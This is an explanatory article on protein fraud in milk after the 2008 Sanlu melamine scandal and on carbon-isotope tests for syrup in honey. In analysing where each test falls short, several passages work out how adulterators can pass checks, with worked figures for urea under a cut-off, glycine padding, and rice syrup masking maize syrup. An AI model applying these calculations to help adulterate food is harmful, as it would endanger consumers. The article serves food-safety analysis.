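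In December 2008, experts convened by the World Health Organization set the tolerable daily intake of melamine at 0.2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. They cautiously estimated from rat studies that a daily dose of 35 milligrams per kilogram gives bladder stones to about 10% of rats. They divided that dose by 200 to allow for differences between species and between individuals, the sensitivity of infants and gaps in the data. They estimated that infants drinking Sanlu formula took in 8.6 to 23.4 milligrams per kilogram a day, about 40 to 120 times the tolerable amount. The upper estimate was two-thirds of the dose that harmed rats, so nearly all of the safety margin was gone.

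Melamine binds in the urine with uric acid, a normal waste product that is more concentrated in infants than in adults. This forms crystals that do not dissolve easily and grow into stones. If stones block the flow of urine from both kidneys, the kidneys can fail. Children who had drunk the formula for longer, or who drank little water, were at greater risk. A urologist at Beijing Children's Hospital said in September 2008 that children who received proper treatment should have no permanent damage. But a later study found kidney abnormalities in 12% of the rural children it examined six months afterwards.

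The role of cyanuric acid, a close chemical relative of melamine, was disputed. In the pet food cases, it had combined with melamine to form the crystals. Experiments on cats, fish and pigs confirmed that the two together damaged kidneys much more than either did alone. Reports that Chinese sellers had used factory scrap, which contains cyanuric acid, suggested the same thing had happened to the infants. But Wu and colleagues found an average of only 1.6 milligrams of cyanuric acid per kilogram of Sanlu formula, against 1,674 of melamine. The two bind one to one and have almost the same molecular weight, so that amount could bind only about a thousandth of the melamine. The children's stones consisted of melamine and uric acid. Cyanuric acid may have made a few cases worse, but the epidemic would have happened without it.

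### How far was the protein test to blame?

Because factories tested for nitrogen, watered milk with added melamine could pass their checks without anyone there being dishonest. This also explains how the problem spread so widely. Official tests found melamine in formula from 22 of 109 producers. The inspection exemptions probably made less difference than they seem to, because inspectors following the existing standards would have measured nitrogen, not melamine.

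But producers that faced the same protein standard sold powder with very different amounts of melamine. Wu and colleagues bought 38 samples of formula from companies other than Sanlu in Gansu shops, and these averaged 4 milligrams of melamine per kilogram. Sanlu's average in the province was 400 times as high. One possible reason is bribery. Zhao Huibin, a dairy farmer near Shijiazhuang, told the New York Times that Sanlu's testers took money to ignore melamine in milk, but this is one farmer's allegation, and Sanlu declined to comment. Differences in suppliers may matter more. The Beijing dairy Sanyuan got 80% of its milk from farms that it owned or partly owned, and all of its products passed the government's melamine tests. Buying milk this way was expensive because large farms had costs about 20% above those of small ones, and Sanyuan's share of the Beijing market had fallen from 80%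 to below 40% in a decade.

The delay had other causes. Sanlu knew about a suspicious chemical in May and had a positive test for melamine on 1 August. In one group of 25 children with stones, the children had drunk contaminated formula for a median of eight months. For a child fed it for the eight months before the recall, the 40 days after the board meeting made up about a sixth of the exposure, and the period since mid-May about half. Earlier disclosure would have spared many children part of the dose, and some probably all of it. It would have come too late to save the first child who died, on 1 May. Preventing that death would have required a different test, or officials who took the complaints of 2005 and 2006 seriously.

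### Dismissals and sentences

The Communist Party removed Shijiazhuang's mayor, Ji Chuntang, on 17 September 2008. On 22 September the city's party secretary also lost his post, and Li Changjiang resigned from the quality agency after an official inquiry blamed his lax supervision. The government ended inspection exemptions for all food producers and sent nearly 5,000 people to supervise infant formula factories.

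On 22 January 2009 a court in Shijiazhuang sentenced Zhang Yujun, the powder maker, and Geng Jinping to death. JURIST's *China court sentences 2 to death over tainted milk scandal* (2009) calls Geng a Sanlu employee, but other accounts say he ran a milk-collecting station. Tian received a life sentence and a fine of 20 million yuan. Three other Sanlu managers received 15, 8 and 5 years in prison, and the court fined the bankrupt company 50 million yuan. Tian appealed, arguing that a Fonterra-appointed director had decided to keep selling the milk, according to JURIST's *China dairy executive appeals life sentence in contaminated milk scandal* (2009). Fonterra acknowledged that one of its directors had given Sanlu a document listing the European Union's melamine limits, but denied ever saying that small amounts were acceptable. China executed Zhang and Geng on 24 November 2009. Courts later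 reduced Tian's sentence to a little over 15 years, with release due in 2024.

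## Did better tests end the faking of protein?

Better tests made melamine a poor way to fake protein, but other ways remain. After 2008, governments set limits for melamine and laboratories learned to find traces of it, and these measures spread quickly. Chemists also worked on tests that measure protein instead of nitrogen, which could expose adulterants that nobody thinks to look for. These tests are common in parts of the dairy trade, but elsewhere buyers still mostly judge protein by nitrogen.

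### Testing for melamine itself

In 2008 no standard method for finding melamine worked on every kind of food. Campden BRI, a British food-testing company, took about a week to develop one, according to Education in Chemistry's *Poisoned by milk* (2018). Its chemists used chromatography to separate the substances in a sample, which travel through a column at different speeds. They then used a mass spectrometer to identify melamine by the mass of its molecules.

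Faster tests soon followed. *Melamine analysis at the forefront* (Watkins, 2009) describes a Swiss technique that takes 30 seconds per sample. Researchers at the University of Minnesota developed a kit in which an enzyme breaks down melamine, releasing ammonia that produces a blue colour. The kit can detect melamine at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram.

Regulators could not ban every trace of melamine. The Food Safety Authority of Ireland explains in *Melamine and its structural analogues* that it gets into food from plastics, can coatings and adhesives, and from the breakdown of the insecticide cyromazine. In July 2010 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN body that writes the international food code, set maximum levels of 1 milligram per kilogram for powdered infant formula and 2.5 milligrams per kilogram for other foods and animal feed. The chair of the responsible committee said in WHO's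 *International experts limit melamine levels in food* (2010) that the levels would help governments tell unavoidable traces from deliberate adulteration. In 2012 Codex added a limit of 0.15 milligrams per kilogram for liquid infant formula, roughly the concentration in powdered formula at its limit once mixed with water.

In April 2011, China issued a formal regulation with the same two main limits. Adding melamine on purpose remained illegal at any level, as China Daily's *China sets melamine levels limit in food products* (2011) reports.

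These limits work because faking protein takes far more melamine than they allow. At 2.5 milligrams per kilogram, melamine raises a protein reading by about 0.001 percentage points. Raising it by even 0.1 points takes about 235 milligrams per kilogram, over 90 times the limit, and the watered milk in the earlier example needed 820. The limits also leave a safety margin. The 5-kilogram baby in the earlier example would get a tenth of the tolerable intake from powder at the limit.

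### What a melamine test misses

A melamine test is a targeted test, so a seller can pass it by using a different adulterant. IFT's *Preventing the Adulteration of Food Protein*, by three scientists from the US Pharmacopeia, which publishes quality standards for medicines and food ingredients, describes how an older adulterant, urea, came back. A German researcher published methods for detecting urea in animal feed in 1959. Concern about urea in wheat later faded, perhaps because monitoring worked, but in 1988 someone spiked wheat with it again, a case that the US Food and Drug Administration's magazine covered. When an adulterant stops appearing, laboratories tend to move their budgets to newer threats, which can make the old adulterant profitable again.

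Urea is also harder to limit than melamine because milk naturally contains it. *Voltamperometric Discrimination of Urea and Melamine Adulterated Skimmed Milk Powder* (Hilding-Ohlsson, Fauerbach and colleagues, 2012) gives a normal range of 180 to 400 parts per million and a usual cut-off of 700. If milk starts at 300, a seller can add about 400 milligrams of urea per kilogram without crossing the cut-off. That adds about 0.12 percentage points of apparent protein. If the milk starts at 3.1% protein and must test at 2.95% or more, the seller can then add roughly 95 grams of water per kilogram instead of 50. This is less water than melamine allowed in 2008, but a urea test with that cut-off would not detect the adulteration.

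Hilding-Ohlsson and colleagues tried a cheap electrical test for melamine and urea. They made "synthetic milk" from water, sugar, salt and one of the two adulterants, mixed it into real skimmed milk at 1% to 20%, and measured the current as they varied the voltage on a gold electrode. The better of their two ways of processing the data put every sample in the right group, down to 85 milligrams of melamine or 121 of urea per litre. But sugar alone also lowered the current, so the result partly depends on the recipe for the synthetic milk. Also, 121 milligrams of urea per litre is well within the natural variation between milks, and the samples did not include most of that variation because they came from only two brands of powder.

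### Measuring protein instead

The simplest improvement for milk is to add a step before the Kjeldahl test. The analyst treats the milk with an acid that makes the protein clump together, then separates the clumps from the liquid, which holds urea, melamine and other small molecules. Measuring only the nitrogen in the clumps gives true protein. In the earlier example, watered milk with melamine read 2.95% crude protein, the same as unadulterated milk at the legal minimum. The watered milk's true protein would be about 2.5%, compared with 2.8% for the unadulterated milk.

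This method existed well before the scandal. *生乳評級的標準* ("Standards for grading raw milk"), by Li Suzhen of Taiwan's Livestock Research Institute, reports a 2002 survey by the International Dairy Federation in which France and the United States already paid farmers for true protein. So the method worked on a commercial scale, at least in countries with large farms and well-equipped laboratories. But adding soy, pea or any other cheap protein that clumps in acid along with the milk protein can still raise the result.

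Amino acid analysis uses hot acid to break protein into its amino acids, then measures each one. Their sum estimates the protein without counting melamine, and their proportions show whether the protein came from milk. *Amino Acid Fingerprinting of Authentic Nonfat Dry Milk and Skim Milk Powder* (Bhandari, Gallegos-Peretz and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest test of using these proportions to check milk powder. Five laboratories in the United States and China ran 274 analyses of 39 genuine powders and found very similar proportions. Glutamic acid made up about 22% of the total and glycine about 2%.

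The laboratories then spiked one of these powders with eight adulterants, each at three or four levels. Pea or rice protein at 2% noticeably raised the share of glycine, as did fish gelatin at 0.3%. Soy protein did so at 1% but not at 2%, a result the researchers attributed to measurement error. Whey protein changed the profile at 1.5%, as did the amino acid arginine at 0.1%. Wheat protein and melamine made no significant difference at any level. A statistical model used to sort all the samples by adulterant got only 55% right.

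Melamine contains no amino acids, so it could not have changed their proportions. To catch it, a laboratory has to compare the sum of the amino acids with the protein figure calculated from nitrogen, which Bhandari and colleagues did not do. Their data suggest this would be difficult, because the five laboratories disagreed so widely on absolute amounts that the researchers worked with percentages instead. In the watered milk example, melamine accounts for 12% of the protein reading, so the two figures would differ by 12%. A laboratory would need much smaller measurement errors than that to support an accusation of fraud. The comparison works better on extreme fraud, such as the Czech feed samples in which amino acids accounted for 10% of the nitrogen or less.

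Dye binding is quicker. *Measuring Protein Content in Food* (Hayes, 2020) reviews several methods, including the Bradford method, in which a dye turns blue when it attaches to protein. Melamine, urea and single amino acids hardly affect the dye. But different proteins bind different amounts of it, so the analyst has to calibrate the test for each food, and an unexpected protein can make the result too high or too low. In 2011, the US Pharmacopeia scientists considered both dye binding and amino acid analysis promising, but said each needed more evaluation and might suit only ingredients that are mostly protein or vary little.

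### Infrared light

Infrared instruments measure how much light a sample absorbs, and a statistical model uses the result to estimate protein content or flag an adulterant. The test takes seconds and uses no chemicals, and dairies already rely on it for routine measurements. However, the model's accuracy is limited by the samples used to build it.

For *Detecting Low Concentrations of Nitrogen-Based Adulterants in Whey Protein Powder*, Zaukuu, Aouadi and colleagues (2020) mixed urea, melamine and the amino acids glycine and taurine into whey powder, alone and in combination, at 0.5% to 3%. A laboratory instrument distinguished all the mixtures at 0.5%, but a handheld one, which an inspector could take to a warehouse, got only 50% to 55% of them right. Even the laboratory instrument confused pure whey with some of the samples spiked with melamine alone. The lowest dose in the study was also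 large, since 0.5% melamine adds about two percentage points of apparent protein.

Later work lowered the detection limit. *Comparison of Multiple NIR Spectrometers for Detecting Low-Concentration Nitrogen-Based Adulteration* covers 819 samples of whey, beef and pea powder, and the best instrument could detect melamine or urea at about 0.1%. Pintilii, Mihaly Cozmuta and colleagues (2026), in *FTIR Spectroscopy Coupled with Principal Component Analysis for Rapid Screening*, reported a detection limit of 1,408 milligrams per kilogram, or 0.14%, for melamine in brown rice flour. That much melamine raises the flour's protein reading from 8.33% to 8.88%. The detection limit is more than 500 times the legal limit, and they propose the method only for picking out suspicious samples for a laboratory to confirm. The median concentration in Sanlu formula in 2008 was about 1,000 milligrams per kilogram,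 so an infrared test with the same detection limit in milk powder would have missed more than half of those samples.

The following table compares how the tests respond to three kinds of adulterant.

| Test | Melamine or urea | Free glycine | Soy or pea protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total nitrogen (Kjeldahl or Dumas) | Counts it as protein | Counts it as protein | Counts it as protein |
| Melamine test | Finds melamine, misses urea | Misses it | Misses it |
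| True protein by acid separation | Leaves it out | Leaves it out | Counts it as protein |
| Sum of amino acids | Leaves it out | Counts it as protein | Counts it as protein |
| Proportions of amino acids | Misses it | Finds larger amounts | Finds larger amounts |
| Dye binding | Leaves it out | Leaves it out | Counts it as protein |
| Infrared | Finds about 0.1% or more with a suitable model | Finds it less reliably | Depends on the model |

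Dairies can also check for added water by measuring milk's freezing point, as Prepared Foods' *PROTEIN-BASED Food Ingredients* mentions. Milk normally freezes at about −0.52 °C because of the sugar and salts dissolved in it. Adding 190 grams of water per kilogram raises the freezing point to around −0.43 °C. The melamine needed to restore the protein reading lowers it by only about 0.01 °C, so a seller would need to add something else, such as salt or sugar, to hide the water.

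### Why nitrogen methods stayed

In June 2009 the US Pharmacopeia brought together experts from universities, government and industry to discuss protein testing. They agreed that trade needed two tests, a general one for nitrogen and a specific one for amino acids. Markus Lipp, the Pharmacopeia's director of food standards, told Watkins that Kjeldahl would be hard to replace because national and international rules for trading protein specify which method to use, generally Kjeldahl. Changing those rules requires many governments and industries to cooperate.

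A replacement also has to be cheap, fast and reliable on everything from wheat gluten to fish meal. The US Pharmacopeia scientists estimate that the world produces at least 400 million tonnes of food protein a year. Kjeldahl and Dumas give comparable results for nearly all of it, while dye binding and infrared need a separate calibration for each product. Once a buyer can add an inexpensive melamine test, the best-known weakness of the nitrogen method seems fixed, which reduces the pressure to replace it.

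China kept the nitrogen method too. The Ministry of Health's *National food safety standard Raw Milk* (2010) refers laboratories to GB 5009.5, a national protein method whose first option is Kjeldahl. The raw milk standard is still in force, and its two 2025 amendments concern the acidity of milk, not its protein.

### Leather protein and cheap amino acids

Hydrolysed leather protein is a subtler adulterant than melamine because it comes from real protein. Leather is mostly collagen, the tough protein in skin and bone, and acid or enzymes can cut it into fragments that dissolve in milk. The fragments contain nitrogen and amino acids, so they raise both the Kjeldahl reading and the amino acid total, but collagen is a poor source of nutrition. China's Ministry of Health put hydrolysed leather protein on its list of non-food substances that people might illegally add to dairy products. The list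 gives a test for hydroxyproline, an amino acid that is common in collagen and almost absent from milk protein.

Bhandari and colleagues' results support testing for hydroxyproline to detect leather protein, although they used fish gelatin, which is also made from collagen, instead of leather. They found hydroxyproline in the gelatin and in milk powder with larger amounts of gelatin added, but in none of the genuine powders or the samples spiked with other adulterants. A seller can't easily remove hydroxyproline from collagen, but can switch to a plant protein without it. The official reference method for detecting soy in skimmed milk powder separates proteins by how fast they move in an electric field, according to *Detection of plant protein in adulterated milk*. The ministry's list shows that officials considered leather protein a plausible threat, but not how much milk contained it.

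The cheap substitutes in protein powders are single amino acids. Zaukuu and colleagues report that adulterators have recently used glycine and taurine, but give no figures for how often. Glycine is 18.6% nitrogen, so with the usual factor of 6.25 each gram registers as 1.16 grams of protein. It is also sweet and a normal part of food. Taurine contains less nitrogen and registers as only 0.7 grams. If a manufacturer replaces a tenth of a whey powder that is 80% protein with glycine, the reading rises to about 84% while the true protein falls to 72%.

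The usual test, which adds up the amino acids after treatment with hot acid, doesn't expose added glycine. The acid also breaks whey protein into free amino acids, so the added glycine looks the same as glycine from the protein. Measuring free amino acids before the acid treatment would reveal it. Comparing the proportions of amino acids would too, because milk protein contains so little glycine that adding half a gram to 100 grams of skimmed milk powder would raise glycine's share by more than half.

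### Tainted milk in 2010

Melamine kept turning up in Chinese milk after the 2008 trials. Two new cases emerged in December 2009, according to DairyReporter's *Codex sets limits for melamine in food to combat adulturation* (2010), and a recall in February 2010 covered more than 170 tons. In July 2010 the authorities seized another batch, of 76 tons according to Curran's *Chinese Authorities Sieze Tainted Milk* (2010) or 64 tonnes according to a Reuters report in Health24's *China lowers dairy protein amount* (2010). Curran reports that some of the products were over 550 times the legal limit. Police traced the batch to the Dongyuan Dairy Factory in Qinghai province, which had not been part of the 2008 recall, and arrested the owner and two employees.

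If Curran means the limit for ordinary foods, the worst products contained about 1,400 milligrams per kilogram, enough to raise the apparent protein content by 0.6 percentage points. That is too much to come from packaging. But the concentration alone can't show whether someone adulterated fresh milk or reused powder left over from 2008.

### Did a lower minimum remove a reason to cheat?

The new raw milk standard took effect on 1 June 2010. It lowered the minimum protein content from 2.95 to 2.8 grams per 100 grams and raised the bacteria limit from 500,000 to 2 million per millilitre, 20 times the limit in Europe and the United States. *Questioning the Standard* (Hu, 2011) reports that Wang Dingmian, president of the Guangdong Provincial Dairy Association, called the standards the lowest in the world and a retreat to the level of 25 years earlier, and blamed pressure from dairy producers.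 Another industry official said the experts had agreed to keep the old bacteria limit and that someone changed it at the last minute. Hu also cites an official of the national dairy association, who said the large dairies Yili and Bright had been responsible for the raw milk standard.

Health ministry officials answered that a lower protein minimum would discourage farmers from adding melamine. At the same news conference, a dairy association official from Heilongjiang said many cows gave low-protein milk because their feed was poor. In Hu's article, the head of Inner Mongolia's dairy association warned that stricter rules would put most milk farmers out of business and cause shortages.

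The officials' argument is sound for some farmers. Those whose undiluted milk contains 2.85% protein failed the old standard but pass the new one, so they no longer need melamine to sell it. The argument is much weaker for people who add water for profit. If their milk starts at 3.1%, they can now add about 107 grams of water per kilogram without melamine, up from about 50. Adding more water with melamine is still profitable, and each gram of melamine hides slightly more water than before. The mixture with 190 grams of added water now needs 0.47 grams of melamine per kilogram instead of 0.82, but that is still almost 190 times the legal limit. A melamine test therefore deters these sellers much more than the lower protein minimum does. The argument also doesn't explain the looser bacteria limit, which has nothing to do with protein.

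### What surveys find today

*Occurrence of Melamine and Cyanuric Acid in Milk* (Čalopek, Bilandžić and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 56 products bought from shops in Zagreb in 2022 and 2023. The tests used chromatography and mass spectrometry, and could measure melamine down to 0.2 milligrams per kilogram. They found no melamine in the milk or infant formula, and small amounts in 6 of the 26 protein supplements. The following table compares these results with earlier surveys summarised in the paper.

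| Survey | Samples | With melamine | Level (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay, 2009 | 40 milk powders | 9 | 0.02–0.08 |
| Turkey, 2010 | Milk powders, part of a survey of 300 dairy products | 8% | Average 0.69 |
| South Africa, 2015 | 138 food supplements | 64 | Average 6.0 |
| Iran, 2018 | 69 infant formulas | 65% | Average 0.73 |
| Croatia, 2022–23 | 26 whey supplements | 6 | 0.20–0.57 |
| Croatia, 2022–23 | 15 milks and 15 infant formulas | 0 | Below 0.2 |

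These averages are all too low to benefit a seller. Even the 6 milligrams per kilogram in the South African supplements adds less than 0.003 percentage points of apparent protein. The South African researchers judged consumers' intake safe, but the supplements' average is more than twice the Codex limit for food. In Iran, 14.5% of the formulas exceeded the stricter limit for infants. Levels like these should be investigated. Under Taiwan's 2022 guidelines on melamine in food, officials are to find the cause of any result above its limits, which may be packaging, pesticide or feed.

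A low concentration of melamine doesn't rule out fraud further up the supply chain. If just 0.2% of a supplement were an ingredient as contaminated as the worst Sanlu powder reported by the authorities, the supplement would match the South African average, and its maker could be unaware of it. Čalopek and colleagues also cite a 2012 study that found between 9 and 258 milligrams per kilogram in infant formula from China and Saudi Arabia. The highest of those results would add 0.1 percentage points to the measured protein content. Packaging is unlikely to explain that result, and the formula may have contained a mix of adulterated and clean milk.

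The recent results suggest that melamine in ordinary shop products is now mostly a trace contaminant, at least in the few countries studied. The samples were small, however, and the Croatian sample came from a single city. Čalopek and colleagues also tested only for melamine and cyanuric acid, so they would not have detected whey powder padded with glycine.

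## How do carbon isotopes reveal syrup in honey, and which syrups escape?

Honey is about four-fifths sugar, mostly fructose and glucose, and factories can make both cheaply from starch. A laboratory can recognise melamine in milk because milk doesn't naturally contain it, but glucose made from maize is the same molecule as glucose from a flower. Honey imported into the EU in 2021 cost an average of €2.32 a kilogram, excluding honey from New Zealand, according to *EU Coordinated action to deter certain fraudulent practices in the honey sector* (Ždiniaková, Lörchner and colleagues, 2023), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). Rice syrup cost €0.40 to €0.60. A seller who replaces half of each kilogram with syrup at €0.50 saves about €0.91.

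Since the late 1970s, laboratories have looked for added sugar in honey by measuring the proportions of carbon isotopes, which differ between groups of plants. This detects syrup from maize or sugar cane. Syrups from rice, wheat and sugar beet have nearly the same isotope values as honey, so adding them hardly changes the result.

### Why maize sugar contains more carbon-13

About 99% of carbon atoms are carbon-12. Nearly all the rest are carbon-13, which has one more neutron and is slightly heavier. Chemists express the ratio of the two as δ13C, which compares a sample with an international standard called Vienna Pee Dee Belemnite:

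δ13C = (ratio in sample ÷ ratio in standard − 1) × 1000.

The result is in parts per thousand (‰), and a negative value means the sample contains less carbon-13 than the standard. Honey at −25‰ has about 10,900 atoms of carbon-13 for every million of carbon-12, and maize syrup at −9.7‰ has about 11,070. To measure a difference this small, an analyst burns a speck of honey and feeds the carbon dioxide into a mass spectrometer, which gives δ13C to within about 0.2‰.

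All these sugars start as carbon dioxide in the air. In most plants, an enzyme called Rubisco captures it directly and first makes a compound with three carbon atoms, so these are called C3 plants. Rubisco reacts slightly faster with carbon dioxide that contains carbon-12. Much of the heavier gas drifts back out through the pores of the leaf, so the plant's sugars contain a smaller share of carbon-13 than the air's carbon dioxide does. C4 plants first capture carbon dioxide with a different enzyme, which has much less preference for carbon-12, and make a compound with four carbon atoms. They move this compound to cells deeper in the leaf and release the carbon dioxide there for Rubisco. Little gas escapes from those cells, so Rubisco uses most of the carbon-13 too.

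About 90% of plants are C3, according to *Methods for verifying honey authenticity*, from the European Commission's Knowledge Centre for Food Fraud and Quality. C4 plants, typically from hot climates, include maize and sugar cane. Both are grasses, which produce no nectar because the wind pollinates them, so bees make honey almost entirely from the nectar of C3 plants.

In *Improved detection of honey adulteration by measuring differences between 13C/12C stable carbon isotope ratios*, Elflein and Raezke (2008) measured the values in the following table or took them from earlier work.

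| Source of carbon | δ13C (‰) |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in air | −7 to −9 |
| High-fructose maize syrup | −9.5 to −9.8 |
| Cane sugar | −10.3 to −12.2 |
| 451 authentic honeys | −23.0 to −27.3 |
| Beet sugar | −24.3 to −26.4 |
| Rice syrup | −26.1 to −27.4 |

### Using the honey's own protein as the reference

The American chemists White and Doner published the first isotope test in 1978. It used the carbon isotope value of the whole honey, and AOAC International adopted it as method 978.17. Laboratories generally accepted honey between −27.5‰ and −23.5‰ and ran a further chemical test on anything between −23.5‰ and −21.5‰.

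Unadulterated honeys vary so much in their isotope values that some could be mixed with a lot of syrup and still pass. Honey that starts at −27.0‰ stays in the accepted range until about 20% of the mixture is maize syrup, while honey that starts at −24.0‰ leaves it at 3.5%. A seller who knew the values could choose the first honey to adulterate. Elflein and Raezke put the test's detection limit at about 20%.

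White and Winters (1989), in *Honey protein as internal standard for stable carbon isotope ratio detection*, allowed for this variation by comparing honey with its own protein. Honey contains a little protein from bees and pollen, whose carbon also comes from the plants around the hive. Syrup contains almost no protein, so adding it changes the honey's δ13C but not the protein's. They measured both values in 50 certified pure honeys and proposed that a difference of 1‰ or more between them indicates adulteration.

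To isolate the protein, the analyst dilutes the honey, adds sodium tungstate and acid, and heats the mixture until the protein clumps. The analyst then washes the protein, burns it and the whole honey separately, and compares their carbon isotope ratios. AOAC adopted this test as method 991.41 in 1991 and a later version as 998.12 in 1998. For the later version, White et al. (1998), in *Stable Carbon-Isotope Ratio Analysis of Honey*, reviewed six years of data from the test to validate it for worldwide use. AOAC International's *C-4 Plant Sugars in Honey* (2023) requires laboratories to measure the honey and the protein on the same instrument because the result depends on a small difference between them.

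### Working out the percentage

Method 998.12 converts the gap into an estimated percentage of C4 sugar:

C4 sugar (%) = 100 × (δ protein − δ honey) / (δ protein − (−9.7)).

The numerator is the difference between the carbon isotope values of the honey and its protein, and the denominator is what that difference would be if the honey were all maize syrup. The constant, −9.7‰, is the average value for high-fructose maize syrup. Cane sugar has slightly less carbon-13, so the formula slightly underestimates how much of it is in the honey. For example, if a fifth of a honey is cane syrup at −11‰, the formula gives about 18%.

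Under the reporting rules in Picarro (2010), an instrument maker's note on the method, only results of 7% or more count as significant, and negative results are reported as 0%. The 7% limit is nearly the same as White and Winters' 1‰ limit. A 1‰ gap gives 7.0% when the protein is at −24.0‰ and 6.5% when it is at −25.0‰.

Suppose a honey and its protein are both at −25.0‰, and a seller adds maize syrup to make up 20% of the mixture. The mixture's value is 0.8 × (−25.0) + 0.2 × (−9.7) = −21.94‰. This differs from the protein's value by 3.06‰, and dividing by 15.3 gives 20%, the share the seller added. If the seller instead replaces half the honey with rice syrup at −26.5‰, the mixture's value moves the other way, to −25.75‰. The formula then gives −4.9%, which the laboratory reports as zero.

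| Mixture | δ13C (‰) | C4 sugar by the formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honey alone | −25.0 | 0% | Passes |
| 80% honey, 20% maize syrup | −21.9 | 20% | Fails |
| 50% honey, 50% rice syrup | −25.75 | −4.9%, reported as 0% | Passes |
| 90% honey, 10% maize syrup | −23.5 | 10% | Fails |
| 45% honey, 45% rice syrup, 10% maize syrup | −24.1 | 5.6% | Passes |

Rice syrup can also hide maize syrup, as the last row shows. Elflein and Raezke found a commercial syrup that blended C3 and C4 sugars in this way, with an average of −19.8‰. When they mixed it into acacia honey at 20%, the formula gave 5.5%, and they estimated that the honey would pass with up to about 27% syrup.

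Some honeys can pass the test with maize syrup added, even without rice syrup. Rogers, Cook and colleagues (2013), in *Modification of AOAC Official Method 998.12 to Add Filtration and/or Centrifugation*, sent five honeys under coded labels to ten laboratories. An American clover honey gave a result between −2% and −3% because its protein contained slightly more carbon-13 than its sugar. The same honey with 15% maize syrup gave only about 11%. By the formula, a seller could add about 9% maize syrup to this honey before it failed. Rogers and colleagues warned that honeys with negative results create an opportunity to blend in adulterated honey.

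Reporting negative results as zero also discards information. One of the six samples in Picarro's note came out at −9.8%, with protein 1.6‰ above the honey. The largest such gap in Elflein and Raezke's 451 authentic honeys was 1.5‰. The note treats the sample as unadulterated. It may be an unusual honey, and the 0.1‰ excess is within measurement error, but a C3 syrup low in carbon-13 could also produce this result.

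### Genuine honeys that fail

The test is reliable only when the protein and the sugar come from plants with similar isotope values. Otherwise, pure honey can fail. The best-known case is manuka honey, from a New Zealand shrub. Buyers pay high prices for it because it contains methylglyoxal, a substance that kills bacteria. GNS Science (2014), a New Zealand research institute, reports that more than $6 million of manuka exports failed the test at foreign borders between 2010 and 2012.

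GNS Science examined 676 manuka honeys and 324 others, and concluded that the main cause of the failures was not beekeepers feeding their bees cane sugar, which they sometimes do when flowers are scarce. In *Modified sugar adulteration test applied to New Zealand honey*, Frew, McComb and colleagues (2013) ruled out tampering after harvest by collecting 64 samples directly from hives, and 37% of the manuka samples still failed.

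An early theory was that pollen caused the failures, because analysts can collect it along with the protein by mistake. Rogers and colleagues tested this by removing the pollen. With the official method, two manuka honeys gave results between 8.5% and 9.2%. After being centrifuged and finely filtered, both passed, with results between 6.3% and 6.8%. But the same treatment lowered the result for the honey with 15% maize syrup from about 11% to between 7.2% and 7.7%, almost low enough to pass. Rogers and colleagues advised against filtering. Frew and colleagues found another reason to doubt the pollen theory, as 60% of their failed manuka honeys also failed an adapted test designed to remove the pollen.

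Rogers, Grainger and Manley-Harris (2014), in *The Unique Manuka Effect*, found a better explanation. Fresh manuka honey contains dihydroxyacetone, which slowly turns into methylglyoxal. They added dihydroxyacetone to clover honey and kept it at 37 °C for 83 days. Its apparent C4 sugar rose from 2.8% to 5.0%, while the same honey without the addition did not change. In four manuka honeys heated for longer, apparent C4 sugar increased by up to 280%. They concluded that the reaction probably lowers the carbon-13 in the remaining protein, which is the reference for the test, so the difference between protein and sugar grows even though the sugar stays the same.

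The most valuable manuka honey is therefore the most likely to fail. Honey with more than 250 milligrams of methylglyoxal per kilogram often does, according to Grainger's *C4 sugar adulteration methodology* (2022). A 2013 statement on the news site Scoop said that foreign authorities had agreed to judge such honeys mainly by the isotope value of the honey itself. That is close to the 1978 approach, which let more syrup go undetected. If the cut-off were still −23.5‰, a manuka honey at −25.0‰ could be mixed with almost 10% maize syrup and still pass.

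Australian honey has a similar problem. Chowdhury, Carter and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of Protein in Australian Honey as an Internal Standard*, tested honey from supermarkets and beekeepers, and 37% failed the official method. The clumps that the method treats as protein also contained other material. Chowdhury and colleagues instead left the mixture unheated for 48 hours, which produced purer protein, and proposed raising the limit from 1‰ to 2‰. No more than 8% then failed. But for honey with protein at −25.0‰, a 2‰ gap corresponds to 13% maize syrup, so the higher limit would protect honest beekeepers but let more syrup through.

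### Measuring each sugar separately

A newer method, liquid chromatography with isotope ratio mass spectrometry (LC-IRMS), measures the sugars in honey one group at a time. The analyst dissolves the honey in water and pumps it through a column that separates fructose, glucose, disaccharides (two linked sugar units, as in table sugar) and trisaccharides (three). Chemicals convert each group to carbon dioxide as it leaves the column, and the mass spectrometer measures the δ13C of the gas. A run takes about 45 minutes.

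Bees make all these sugars from the same nectar, so their isotope values should be close together. Elflein and Raezke checked this on their 451 authentic honeys from 25 countries. Fructose and glucose both averaged −25.5‰, and the difference between them had a standard deviation of 0.3‰. The other differences, including comparisons with the protein, had standard deviations of up to 0.7‰. Multiplying these standard deviations by three and rounding gave limits of ±1.0‰ for fructose against glucose and ±2.1‰ for the rest.

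The method is very sensitive to maize syrup because disaccharides and trisaccharides make up less than a tenth of the sugar in a typical honey. A small amount of syrup that contains them can change their isotope values a lot. One commercial honey passed under the protein-based formula, with a result of 5.4%. But its trisaccharides were at −16.2‰ and its fructose at −24.7‰, and the difference of 8.5‰ was four times the limit.

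LC-IRMS also lowered the detection limit for the blended C3 and C4 syrup from about 27% to about 8%. The syrup's glucose came mostly from C4 plants and its fructose mostly from C3 plants, so adding it to honey widened the difference between the two sugars' carbon isotope values.

The limits are uncertain because they depend on which honeys were tested. In an earlier study of 54 honeys, fructose and glucose differed by at most 0.5‰. Elflein and Raezke tested 451 honeys and found a maximum difference of 1.0‰. Testing more honeys may reveal larger natural differences, and widening the limits to accept those honeys would let more syrup go undetected. The proposed limits equal the largest differences among the 451 honeys, so these samples can't be used to estimate how often the limits would reject other genuine honeys.

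Results also vary between laboratories. Aries, de Rudder and colleagues compared 14 laboratories' results for six honeys in *Determination of 13C/12C ratios of saccharides in honey by liquid chromatography* (2020). Fructose and glucose values typically varied by 0.2‰ to 0.4‰, and trisaccharide values by up to 0.7‰. The researchers judged this precise enough to detect syrup. But if the errors in fructose and glucose are independent, the difference between the two values varies by up to about 0.5‰, half the limit, so a borderline honey can pass in one laboratory and fail in another. In *A Honey of an Issue*, the beekeeper Peter Awram, whose company sells a competing honey test, says that sellers take advantage of this by looking for a laboratory that gives the answer they want.

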